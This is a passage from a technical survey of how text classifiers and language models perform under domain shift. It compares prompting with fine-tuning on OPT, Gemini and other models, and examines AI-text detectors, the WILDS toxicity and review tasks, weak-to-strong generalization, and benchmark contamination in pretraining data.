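The choice of test set for the horizontal axis can determine which models look robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed accuracy on ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it showed accuracy on a YFCC test set. A model does relatively badly on a source it didn't train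 on, so putting that source on the horizontal axis moves the model's point left and makes it appear above the line.

Their remedy is to predict the out-of-domain score from two in-domain scores, x and y, one for each training source:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b).

With a second in-domain test, the baseline for predicting out-of-domain accuracy is a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues applied this method to models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images. These models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only in-domain test, and zero when a LAION test was added.

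The same could be true of prompted language models. Those that Awadalla and colleagues studied learned mostly from web text and didn't specialize in SQuAD, so they should do relatively badly on it and lie above the line. The decline in effective robustness between 16 and 1,024 examples fits this account, because each added example makes SQuAD more in-domain for the model, but it fits equally well with the view that fine-tuning destroys some general ability. Telling the two explanations apart would take an in-domain test for the pretraining text. Shi and colleagues point out that their method requires full knowledge of each model's training data, which developers of the largest models rarely publish.

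Effective robustness is also hard to interpret when a model has seen the benchmarks with their answers. If it has seen only SQuAD's answers, its inflated SQuAD score moves its point to the right and makes it look fragile. If it has seen only the answers to the other datasets, it looks robust. If it has seen all of them, it may score 97% on both axes. The invented line above predicts about 91.5% out of domain for a model with 97% in-domain, so this model would have an effective robustness of 5.5 points from memorizing two tests. The labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" aren't useful for such a model, and its height above the line only compares its scores on two tests with those of other models.

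Measurements within a single run avoid part of this difficulty. Pretraining ends before fine-tuning begins, so a model's exposure to a test set is the same at every checkpoint, and any change in its score must come from fine-tuning. Boglioni and colleagues saw no sign of outright memorization, but their checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive about whether OPT or OLMo2 had seen the NLI test sets. Exposure could therefore explain why OLMo2-32B leads OPT-30B by 20 points on PAWS, but not why OPT's scores swing up and down during fine-tuning.

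## In-context learning and fine-tuning compared on the same model

Large prompted models looked more robust than small fine-tuned ones in BOSS, on some tasks in the domain grid, and in the study of over 350 question-answering models. A developer choosing between those models can use these results directly, but they don't show whether in-context learning generalizes better than fine-tuning, because the two groups of models differ in much more than the method. To compare the methods themselves, researchers have to apply both to the same model with the same examples.

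### What differs besides the method

The models differ most obviously in size. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) cite a comparison in which Si and colleagues found prompted GPT-3 more robust than a fine-tuned RoBERTa Large. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as RoBERTa Large. Larger models usually score higher on new domains however they learn the task, so such a comparison would favour prompting even if the method made no difference.

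The two methods also get different amounts of labelled data. Si and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues in BOSS, fine-tuned on a complete training set but put only a few examples in the prompt. This could bias the comparison in either direction. More examples give a model more to learn from, but the model also learns more regularities that hold only in the source domain.

Many of the models that researchers prompt have already been fine-tuned. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo to follow instructions before releasing it, and Google did the same with Flan-T5. If such a model does well on a new domain, the reason may be its instruction training or benchmark data in its pretraining text, rather than prompting.

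Finally, the quality of fine-tuning varies between studies. Awadalla and colleagues found that models using their existing output layer were more robust than models with a new answer layer. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that the studies in which prompting did better had stopped fine-tuning too early. One of those studies used a single pass through the training data. Their argument is less convincing for Awadalla and colleagues, who made ten passes through SQuAD, or roughly a million examples.

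### Seven sizes of OPT

Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of Meta's OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Meta had pretrained all seven on the same text but not trained them to follow instructions. For each test, the researchers drew 16 labelled examples at random, then either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 40 passes. They repeated this with ten different draws.

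With both methods, the model read the input, and its answer was whichever of "Yes" or "No" had the higher probability as the next word. Fine-tuning therefore kept the existing output layer.

For NLI, the examples came from MNLI, without its neutral class, or from RTE, a smaller collection with two labels. The out-of-domain test was the lexical overlap part of HANS. For paraphrases, the examples came from the Quora question pairs and the test was PAWS. The paraphrase results are of little use, because even on Quora questions only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than giving the same answer every time.

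The table shows the model's score on HANS after fine-tuning minus its score with prompting, in points. Mosbach and colleagues used the in-domain score to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
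| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 30 billion | +2 | +3 |

A fine-tuned model the size of RoBERTa Large scores 7 to 9 points lower than a prompted model with 30 billion weights, which matches the pattern in earlier studies. Here, the prompted model's advantage disappears when the two models are the same size. A fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion weights also does slightly better than a prompted model more than four times as large.

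The ties between small models mean little, because both methods were close to guessing on HANS. Even the best fine-tuned models, with 13 billion parameters, averaged only about 14 points more than the smallest prompted model, which was probably guessing. The two methods scored about the same on the data the examples came from. The 30-billion-parameter prompted model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 61.7% on RTE.

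Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the two methods generalize similarly, with fine-tuning often ahead. They also write that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion weights, which the table does not show. In their main plots, large fine-tuned models often do as well on HANS as in-domain, but they chose when to stop training by the score on HANS. This favours fine-tuning, since a prompted model has no stopping point. It also uses labels from the target domain, so the plots show what fine-tuning can reach, which a developer without such labels may not match.

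### Unstable scores during fine-tuning

The stopping point matters because HANS accuracy can change abruptly while a model trains. In some runs of OPT with 13 billion weights, it changed dramatically after about 75 steps, although the runs differed only in which examples they used. Only the largest models did well on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the stopping point by in-domain score, but smaller ones also did well when they chose it by HANS score. When they stopped by HANS score and trained the model with 2.7 billion weights on RTE examples, 7 of 10 runs were at least as accurate on HANS as on RTE.

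They also found that 50 random HANS examples could guide the choice, since accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the whole test over the course of training. HANS consists of many near-copies of a few templates, so 50 examples from a more varied domain might be a poorer guide. A developer with 50 labelled texts from the new domain could also add them to the training data or put them in the prompt.

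Prompting is also unstable. The 30-billion-parameter model generalized well to HANS with only 4 of 10 draws of MNLI examples, and results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 128 raised the HANS accuracy of the larger fine-tuned models, while the smallest models improved only in-domain. Prompting could not use as many examples, because 32 from RTE already exceeded OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this limitation no longer applies.

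On RTE, Mosbach and colleagues also compared ways of fine-tuning. Keeping the output layer worked better than adding a new one, and LoRA did about as well as updating all the weights. They repeated the main comparison with Pythia, another family of models without instruction training. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 8 points in the model with 6.9 billion weights and by 6 points in the one with 12 billion.

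These results come from a single challenge set, and a method that avoids the word-overlap shortcut may still do badly on tweets or legal contracts.

### Languages invented for the test

A matched comparison on public datasets can still be distorted if the model saw those datasets in pretraining. If it was pretrained on MNLI with its labels, for example, both methods may only elicit memorized answers, and one may do so more than the other. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented languages.

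A formal language is a set of strings that a list of rules can produce. In one of the languages, a rule replaces a symbol with "3 1" half the time and with "1 2 3" the other half. Rules at higher levels arrange these pieces into larger groups. A program starts from a single symbol and applies the rules until only digits remain. Producing the sample string in the paper takes 23 choices between two equally likely options, so the program would produce it about once in eight million tries.

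The pretraining data can't have included the labeled test strings, because the program generates the strings and no website lists them with labels. Ghosh and colleagues also kept the training and test strings separate. Pretraining still affected the results. When they replaced the digits with tokens that are very rare in pretraining text and left the rules unchanged, prompting performed much worse, while fine-tuning performance changed less.

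Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion weights, and gave each up to 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They gave no instructions, so the wording of a prompt could not affect the result. The probability that a model assigns to a correct string is not comparable between the two methods, because the prompted model computes it after processing hundreds of other strings. They therefore checked whether a model assigns higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one wrong, missing or extra symbol. The score is the chance that a random correct string gets a higher probability than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

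Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in-domain. All the models scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. With 32 strings in the prompt, the average score by family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral, and only a few models came close to their fine-tuned versions.

For the out-of-domain test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the language. The first change turned "1 2 3" into "1 3 2". In-context learning and fine-tuning performed equally on these languages, and both did well only on the one with a single changed rule.

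That equality is weaker evidence about generalization across domains than it seems, because the experiment changes a rule of the language. A string with "1 3 2" in that position is wrong in the original language and right in the new one, so the change affects P(Y | X). A model that had learned the original rules perfectly would reject the string, and its examples contain no evidence that the rule changed. The experiment therefore shows that neither method lets a model guess an arbitrary rule change. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend prompting for unfamiliar languages because they say it leaves the model's general knowledge intact, but their scores show no such advantage.

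Ghosh and colleagues also ran the comparison on MNLI, using test pairs from either the same genre as the examples or other genres. Fine-tuning beat prompting in both cases once there were enough examples. They think this contradicts their main result and attribute it to the vague boundaries between domains in natural text. A simpler explanation is that the task hardly changes between MNLI genres, even though the text does, so a method that does better in one genre also does better in others. They also suspect that Qwen2.5, which scored far above the other models, had seen MNLI in pretraining. That is possible, but it could also have scored higher because it is a better model.

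### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Prompting has a clearer advantage when the examples contain new facts and the model is tested on what follows from them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the same statements either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and invented the facts so that it could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

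One dataset from earlier work describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always comes before the description in training. The test gives one of these descriptions and asks the model to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names of other celebrities, who had appeared in both orders in training, because it had learned the spurious cue of which names tend to come after descriptions.

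Lampinen and colleagues then used statements about nonsense creatures. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Other items required combining two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Prompting did better than fine-tuning on both, though its lead on the reversed comparisons was smaller than with the celebrities.

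The largest dataset contained 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by an invented word. The gap narrowed on this dataset because fine-tuning on its own allowed some correct reversals, perhaps because other documents supported the same conclusion by another route. The prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, since longer prompts confused the model, but prompting still did better on average. For categories about which the documents gave a single fact, prompting was hardly better than fine-tuning.

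A developer can transfer much of this advantage to the weights. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents and write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, then fine-tuned on the documents and these additions. This matched prompting on the celebrities and often beat it on the categories. The method takes extra computation before deployment, but the facts no longer have to be in every prompt.

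These results don't conflict with those of Mosbach and colleagues, because the two studies test different things. In most NLI, as in sentiment analysis, the examples mostly show a model which task to do, and it learned much of what the task requires in pretraining. The celebrities are new to the model, so everything it knows about them comes from the examples. A company would be in a similar position if it fine-tuned a model on its manuals and customers then phrased their questions the other way round from the manuals. Lampinen and colleagues used only one model, and their invented words may have made prompting harder than real words would have.

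### Shifts of topic, domain and label proportions

Another argument against fine-tuning concerns labels. Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, studied eleven classification tasks, most of them about arguments. In some, the test topics were absent from training, so a model might train on arguments about nuclear energy and be tested on arguments about health care. In others, the source or language differed between training and test.

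The table shows their results for DeBERTa-v3 on the seven English tasks. Scores are F1 averaged over the classes. The in-domain model was trained on a random mixture that includes the test topics or domains, so the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain scores is similar to a target drop. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the model's output layer, as in the experiments by Mosbach and colleagues. The last column shows how much the label proportions differ between training and test data, where 0 means they are the same.

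| Task | What changes | In-domain | Fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | Topic | 89.0 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 0.1 |
| Argument similarity | Topic | 78.4 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 0.4 |
| Argument for or against | Topic | 75.2 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 1.6 |
| Relevance of evidence | Topic | 80.6 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 7.1 |
| Product reviews | Domain | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
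| Entailment | Domain | 95.4 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 12.8 |
| Stance | Domain | 63.3 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 70.8 |

Fine-tuned models lost the most on entailment and stance, where the label proportions differ most between domains. Waldis and Gurevych report that ChatGPT, prompted with examples, was worse than the fine-tuned models on average but did particularly well on tasks of this kind. They conclude that gradient-based learning biases a model towards the label proportions of its training data. If most training texts oppose a proposal, the model can lower its training error by predicting opposition whenever it is unsure, and it will keep doing so in a domain where most texts are in favour.

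The mechanism is plausible, but support for it comes mainly from two tasks, stance and entailment. Argument quality has nearly equal label proportions and still lost more than 10 points, while the evidence task, with the third-largest difference in label proportions, lost only about 3. The stance data combine tweets, news and debate posts, which differ in style and probably in what annotators counted as neutral. The entailment task includes HANS, whose difficulty has little to do with label proportions. No experiment in the table changes only the label proportions.

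Besides being prompted, ChatGPT is much larger than DeBERTa-v3, and Waldis and Gurevych warn that its training data may have included the test data. A later version of the study, *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023), adds Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and Orca 2 with 13 billion. It recommends prompting for domain shifts with very different label proportions and prompt-based fine-tuning for new topics. The models are still not matched, so this advice applies to these models, and differences in performance can't be attributed to the methods.

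Comparisons within DeBERTa-v3 are cleaner. Prompt-based fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on ten of the eleven tasks, including all seven in the table. Linear probing beat ordinary fine-tuning only on entailment, although the theory of feature distortion predicts an advantage for linear probing.

### Demonstrations from the wrong domain

How much the source domain matters for a prompted model depends on how the model uses the examples in its prompt. If it uses them only to see which labels are available and relies on its pretraining for what "positive" means, examples from the wrong domain should do little harm. If it infers a labelling rule from them, it can also pick up the source domain's peculiarities, such as using "neutral" for three-star reviews.

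Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested whether models follow the examples in a prompt by giving them misleading ones. They swapped the examples' labels, marking positive reviews "negative" and vice versa, but left the correct test answers unchanged. A model that follows the examples falls below 50% accuracy, while one that ignores them keeps its accuracy. Averaged over the datasets, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples, while the accuracy of small models hardly changed.

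A second experiment replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so a model could succeed only by working out the rule. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-trained version of PaLM, learned better than PaLM from "foo" and "bar" but was worse at following swapped labels. Its accuracy against the original labels never fell clearly below 50%, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%.

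These results suggest that examples from the wrong domain should affect large models without instruction training the most, because these models follow examples even when the examples contradict the labels' ordinary meaning. Instruction-trained models should be less sensitive if the labels are ordinary words. In BOSS, changing the source of the examples affected gpt-3.5-turbo's sentiment scores less than LLaMA-7B's, although the two models also differ in size and pretraining. However, swapping labels is a far more extreme change than any ordinary change of domain, and each accuracy in the swapped-label tests comes from only 100 test items per dataset.

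A direct test needs two domains that differ substantially. SST and other Rotten Tomatoes reviews come from the same site, so taking examples from one and testing on the other would be a mild test. A small effect there would be weak evidence that the effect is also small when moving from product reviews to tweets.

### Which parts of the question are settled

Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on the same model give fairly good evidence that fine-tuning itself doesn't cause the poor out-of-domain scores of small fine-tuned models. On HANS, fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better at nearly every size in two families of models, and the apparent advantage of prompting returned only when the prompted model was much larger than the fine-tuned one. According to the distortion theory, fine-tuning does damage when a new final layer starts far from the right values. Mosbach and colleagues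 kept the existing layer, so their result is compatible with that theory.

Comparisons that use equal numbers of examples show which method gets more out of the same data. But developers often have thousands of labelled texts and can fit only some of them into a prompt. The extra data available for fine-tuning may affect out-of-domain performance more than the choice of method does, though it isn't clear whether it helps or hurts. More fine-tuning data improved the large OPT models on HANS, but in Awadalla and colleagues' study it lowered effective robustness in question answering. These results are compatible, because effective robustness can fall even when a model's out-of-domain score rises, if its in-domain score rises faster.

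The matched studies also cover few ordinary domain shifts. HANS is a challenge set, the invented languages change the rules of the task, and the genres of MNLI are too similar to lower a model's accuracy much. None of these studies compares both methods on one large model when a classifier moves from product reviews to tweets, or when a question-answering model moves from Wikipedia to Reddit.

The matched comparisons also cover a limited range of models. Ghosh and colleagues tested no instruction-trained models, and Lampinen and colleagues left reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to future work. Such steps might let a model combine facts from its weights that it would otherwise use only in the order it learned them, which would reduce the advantage of having those facts in the prompt. None of the comparisons includes fine-tuning by reinforcement learning,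 which rewards a model for correct answers instead of training it to reproduce labelled ones. A model fine-tuned this way could still learn a shortcut that earns the reward in the source domain but fails in another.

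## Domain shift in applied text classifiers

Schools, publishers and websites run text classifiers on writing that the developers never saw, and a wrong label can lower a student's grade or get a harmless comment removed. These uses involve ordinary changes of topic, source and author, which were mostly missing from the matched comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning. Some errors are also much more harmful than others in these settings.

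### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text, and flags the text if that probability is above a threshold. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa Large for this task on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten domains, including opinion posts, news, stories and Yelp reviews. The machine-written texts come from 27 language models. They then trained ten more detectors, each on nine of the domains, and tested each on the remaining one. The 27 language models were the same in training and testing, so only the kind of text changed.

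Falsely accusing a human writer is harmful, so the main score is the percentage of machine-written texts that a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of human-written texts. The second score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher probability of being machine-written than a random human-written one. Random guessing would score 50%. All the detectors in the table were trained on MAGE.

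| Test text | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, all ten domains in training | 98.2 | 80.1 |
| MAGE, held-out domain (average of ten) | 93.4 | 58.8 |
| Best held-out domain (Reddit opinion posts) | 98.7 | 86.6 |
| Worst held-out domain (news, from XSum) | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| HC3, answers by people and ChatGPT | 98.8 | 89.6 |
| Academic peer reviews | 93.1 | 52.9 |
| MIRAGE, mixed texts from 17 models | 78.7 | 24.2 |
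| FAID, academic writing | 71.8 | 3.8 |

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, leaving a domain out of training lowered the detection rate for machine-written texts by about 21 points, but AUROC by only about 5. They give no score for each domain when it is part of the training data, so both losses are approximate, and the news texts may be hard to classify even when the training data includes news.

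The detector caught more machine-written text in HC3 than in MAGE, although the topics and the language model were new to it. ChatGPT wrote all of HC3's machine answers, and early ChatGPT was probably easier to recognize than a mixture of 27 models. Even on medical answers, the hardest of HC3's five domains, the detector caught 82.0%. It scored better on this transfer than on the one within MAGE, although Shen and colleagues describe the transfer to HC3 as harder.

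### Confident errors and fixed thresholds

Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 test texts from the ten held-out domains, half of them human-written. The detectors gave 99.4% of these texts a probability of being machine-written of either at most 5% or at least 95%, but only 69% of those confident predictions were right. Nearly all of the roughly 3,080 confident errors were among the 3,019 human texts, out of 5,000, that the detectors rated at least 95% likely to be machine-written. The detectors missed very little machine-written text. Sending only the uncertain cases to a person would catch almost none of these errors. In the 2020 comparison, the sentiment classifiers' confidence was also a poor sign of unfamiliar text.

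The scores at 1% false positives understate this problem, because Shen and colleagues chose the threshold for each domain using that domain's own labelled texts. A developer without such texts has to keep the old threshold. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, of which language models wrote 500. At the rates for held-out domains, a detector with the ideal threshold flags 294 of the 500 along with 95 human-written essays, so about a quarter of the essays it flags are human-written. With a fixed threshold of 95%, it flags nearly all 500 along with about 5,700 human-written essays.

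A second test in MAGE, on news, dialogue summaries, biomedical text and film reviews, gives similar evidence. GPT-4 wrote the machine-generated texts. The detector's AUROC was 96.9, close to its in-domain 98.2, but its average accuracy over the two classes fell from 89.2% to 76.0%. Because the detector still ranked the texts well, much of the loss probably came from a decision threshold that no longer suited them.

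### More sources or a few local labels

Adding source datasets helped but did not close the gap. Shen and colleagues pooled three of their four benchmarks, fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on the mixture, and tested it on the fourth. The table compares its AUROC with that of detectors trained on a single benchmark.

| Test benchmark | Three other benchmarks pooled | Best single other benchmark | The benchmark itself |
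|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| MIRAGE | 86.8 | 82.8 | 97.6 |
| FAID | 82.8 | 92.0 | 99.7 |
| MAGE | 61.0 | 60.5 | 98.2 |

Pooling looks better when compared with the average single source, since a developer can't know in advance which source will transfer best. It beat the average of the three single sources on all four benchmarks. On FAID, for instance, the single-source detectors had AUROCs of 71.8, 78.5 and 92.0, an average of 80.8. Some of those detectors used the smaller RoBERTa Base, which may have lowered the average. Shen and colleagues report only AUROC for the pooled detectors, and they say this measure hides the failure on human text.

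Labelled text from the new domain helped far more in one case. In FAID, the task is to classify text as human-written, machine-written or a mixture of the two. RoBERTa Base scored 93.7% on the academic writing it had trained on, 92.7% on academic text from unseen language models, and 72.7% on essays from the English exam IELTS. After further fine-tuning on labelled IELTS essays, it scored 91.5% on them. Nearly all of the 21-point drop on the essays was therefore a failure to transfer, and the new kind of writing lowered the score much more than the new language models did.

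Ten labelled texts per class gave a smaller gain within MAGE. Shen and colleagues first trained a version of RoBERTa to adapt quickly to new domains, then adapted it with these examples. It caught 62.5% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary detector, and a combination of the two caught 69.0%. They write that the combination improved on the ordinary detector in all ten domains, which is true of AUROC, but at 1% false positives it caught fewer machine-written answers from a Reddit forum (63.6% against 66.2%). They ran the domain-shift experiments with a single random seed, so small differences like this may be due to chance.

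### Comments that mention a group

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as a change of hospital or camera. Two are text classification tasks, and the model for both was DistilBERT.

The first task is to label comments on news articles as toxic or harmless. Koh and colleagues divided the test comments into 16 overlapping subsets, based on which of eight groups, such as Muslims or women, they mention and whether they are toxic. DistilBERT's accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on its worst subset. This 36-point gap is between average and worst-subset accuracy, not between one source and another, because the training data come from the same website as the test data and include comments about every group.

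Much of the gap exists because toxic comments are rare. Of the 13,361 test comments that mention Christians, 1,260 are toxic, so a classifier that flagged none of them would be 90.6% accurate. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and harmless comments equally often during training, accuracy on the worst subset rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. Also balancing the training data by whether a comment mentions Black people raised worst-subset accuracy to 70.0% at best.

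A classifier trained to balance the two classes can still flag many harmless comments as toxic. Among comments that mention Black people, one such classifier correctly labeled 72.2% of the harmless ones and 79.6% of the toxic ones. The test set has 3,335 harmless and 1,537 toxic comments of this kind, so the classifier flagged about 930 harmless comments and 1,220 toxic ones. Roughly 43% of the comments it flagged were harmless.

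Some of these subsets may be harder to label. Koh and colleagues suggest that annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain groups. Measuring the target drop would settle this, but the groups are too small to train a separate model on each. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people.

### Reviews by new customers

The second task is to predict the star rating, from one to five, of an Amazon review by a customer whose reviews are not in the training data. DistilBERT's average accuracy was 71.9%. Koh and colleagues also ranked the customers by the model's accuracy on their reviews, and accuracy at the 10th percentile was 53.8%.

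The 18-point gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy on new customers was nearly as large, at 17.4 points, for customers whose other reviews were in the training data. Those customers had an average of 74.7% and a 10th percentile of 57.3%, and both scores were only about 3 points lower for new customers. Part of the gap is due to chance, because each customer has only 75 test reviews. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%.

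Customers also use star ratings differently. One reviewer in the dataset gave five stars to shoes while complaining that their colour fades quickly. A model can't predict such a rating from the text unless it knows the reviewer's habits, so P(Y | X) differs between reviewers. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed for distribution shifts, and all did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning at the 10th percentile.

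Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets with large performance drops. Their appendix lists the shifts that caused no drop, including shifts to Amazon reviews from other product categories and years and to Yelp reviews by other users. WILDS therefore overstates how much performance a sentiment classifier usually loses under domain shift, much as BOSS does.

### Newer models on the same reviews

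Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a small model can supervise a larger one on unfamiliar data, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and the WILDS reviews, they trained the small model on reviews with true ratings, had it label reviews by new customers, and trained the large model on those labels. The table gives average accuracy on new customers.

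| Small model → large model | Small model, true ratings from the source | Large model, small model's labels | Large model, true ratings from new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → Qwen2.5 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 75.7 |

Only the small models' scores measure how well a classifier carries over to new customers without help. Llama 3.2 1B scored 69.7% on customers from the training data and 1.6 points lower on new customers. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 67.7% on customers from the training data and 1.4 points lower on new ones. DistilBERT's accuracy fell 2.0 points between the corresponding WILDS test sets, from 74.7% to 72.7%. The newer models lost about as little as DistilBERT but were less accurate, although they have many times more weights. This comparison is rough because Jeon and colleagues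 tested on only a fifth of the reviews by new customers and used different training settings.

These scores are averages over all customers, so they can't show whether newer models treat customers more evenly. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, and models released since then may do better.

In every out-of-domain text experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the large model did better than the small model whose labels it was trained on. They stress that the large model can do worse, but this happened on images, including 11 of 19 kinds of distorted photograph. Agarwal and Nenkova also found that an old model's labels for newer text were useful. Jeon and colleagues' method combines the labels of three small models and gives more weight to the reliable ones, which raised the three large models' scores to between 70.2% and 71.3%. A developer with plenty of unlabelled text from the new domain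 could use either approach.

In the same experiment on medical exams, Qwen2.5 0.5B trained on questions from an Indian exam (MedMCQA) and then answered 25.7% of the questions on a US exam (MedQA) correctly. Guessing would give 25% if each question has four options. Meditron 7B, a model adapted to medicine, reached only 27.6% after training on US questions with true answers, and the 70B version reached 36.4%. There is no score for Qwen2.5 0.5B on the Indian exam, so the drop in accuracy between the two exams can't be calculated. Its low score on the US exam probably reflects weak medical knowledge more than the change of exam.

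### Costs, and the missing control

Researchers who study applied classifiers have to decide which errors matter most. Accuracy on the worst subset counts flagging a harmless comment and missing a toxic one as equally bad, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system might weigh them differently. A website could raise its threshold to remove fewer harmless comments, though this would leave more toxic ones up. Passing uncertain cases to human moderators doesn't reliably help the worst-off groups. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure worsened its performance on minority groups.

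These studies show how much the fine-tuning data matter when the pretraining stays the same, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because every classifier in them started from a pretrained model. At a 1% false positive rate, RoBERTa detectors caught 52.9% of machine-written peer reviews when trained on MAGE, 83.2% when trained on FAID and 89.1% when trained on MIRAGE. An older RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text caught 11.3%. Model size matters less. Among the detectors trained on pooled benchmarks, RoBERTa Large had an AUROC 3 to 5 points higher than RoBERTa Base on all four tests.

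To measure what pretraining contributes, researchers would have to train the same network from random weights on the same data, as Tu and colleagues did for NLI. Earlier exposure to the reviews would still be a problem, because the pretraining text of Llama and Qwen may include many of these Amazon reviews.

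## Searching pretraining data for benchmark text and its sources

If Llama or Qwen was pretrained on the Amazon test reviews from WILDS, those reviews are in-domain relative to the pretraining data. They are still out-of-domain relative to the labelled training examples, which include no reviews by the same customers. Whether a test counts as out-of-domain can therefore depend on whether it is compared with the labelled examples alone or with everything the model was trained on.

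### Two things to compare a test with

Suppose a developer trains a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews and tests it on IMDb film reviews. The film reviews are a new domain relative to the product reviews. If the classifier started from BERT, they are also new relative to the pretraining text, which was Wikipedia and books. They probably aren't new relative to T5's pretraining text, because Google pretrained T5 on C4, a cleaned copy of the English pages in the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and IMDb reviews are public web pages.

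*BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper about a language model for finance, notes that two common pretraining corpora, C4 and the Pile, both include copies of Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists Wikipedia and the *New York Times* among the 25 websites with the most text in C4. The table compares four tests with the labelled examples and with two pretraining corpora.

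| Labelled examples → test | Source of the test text, compared with the labelled examples | Compared with BERT's pretraining text | Compared with C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → new Wikipedia questions | Same | Same | Same |
| SQuAD → *New York Times* questions | New | New | Same |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | New | Same | Same |
| Amazon reviews → IMDb | New | New | Probably the same |

When a BERT model loses points between NewsQA and SQuAD, the loss must come from the questions, the way annotators marked answers, or a difference in difficulty, because BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia. On the *New York Times* questions, BERT's drop includes the effect of an unfamiliar source and T5's does not, so the two drops don't measure the same thing.

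### Three levels of exposure

A pretraining corpus can contain a test's domain, the test's own texts, or those texts together with their answers.

If the pretraining data contains text from the benchmark's source but not the benchmark examples, the model learns the vocabulary, subjects and style of that kind of text. This should raise its score on anything from the same source, including reviews written later, so the improvement is real. But the benchmark score can overstate how well the model will do for a developer whose texts are not on the web, such as hospital notes, because the model lacks this advantage on them.

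If the pretraining corpus contains a benchmark's texts without the answers, the model may predict those texts better, and it may have learned the facts in a Wikipedia passage before it is given the question. Any gain applies only to the texts in the corpus, and it should be small in sentiment analysis, because a review without its label gives the model no new information about the labelling rule.

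If the pretraining data contains a benchmark's answers as well as its text, the model can recall them. It can then score as high as 100% without being able to do the task, and none of that gain carries over to new text.

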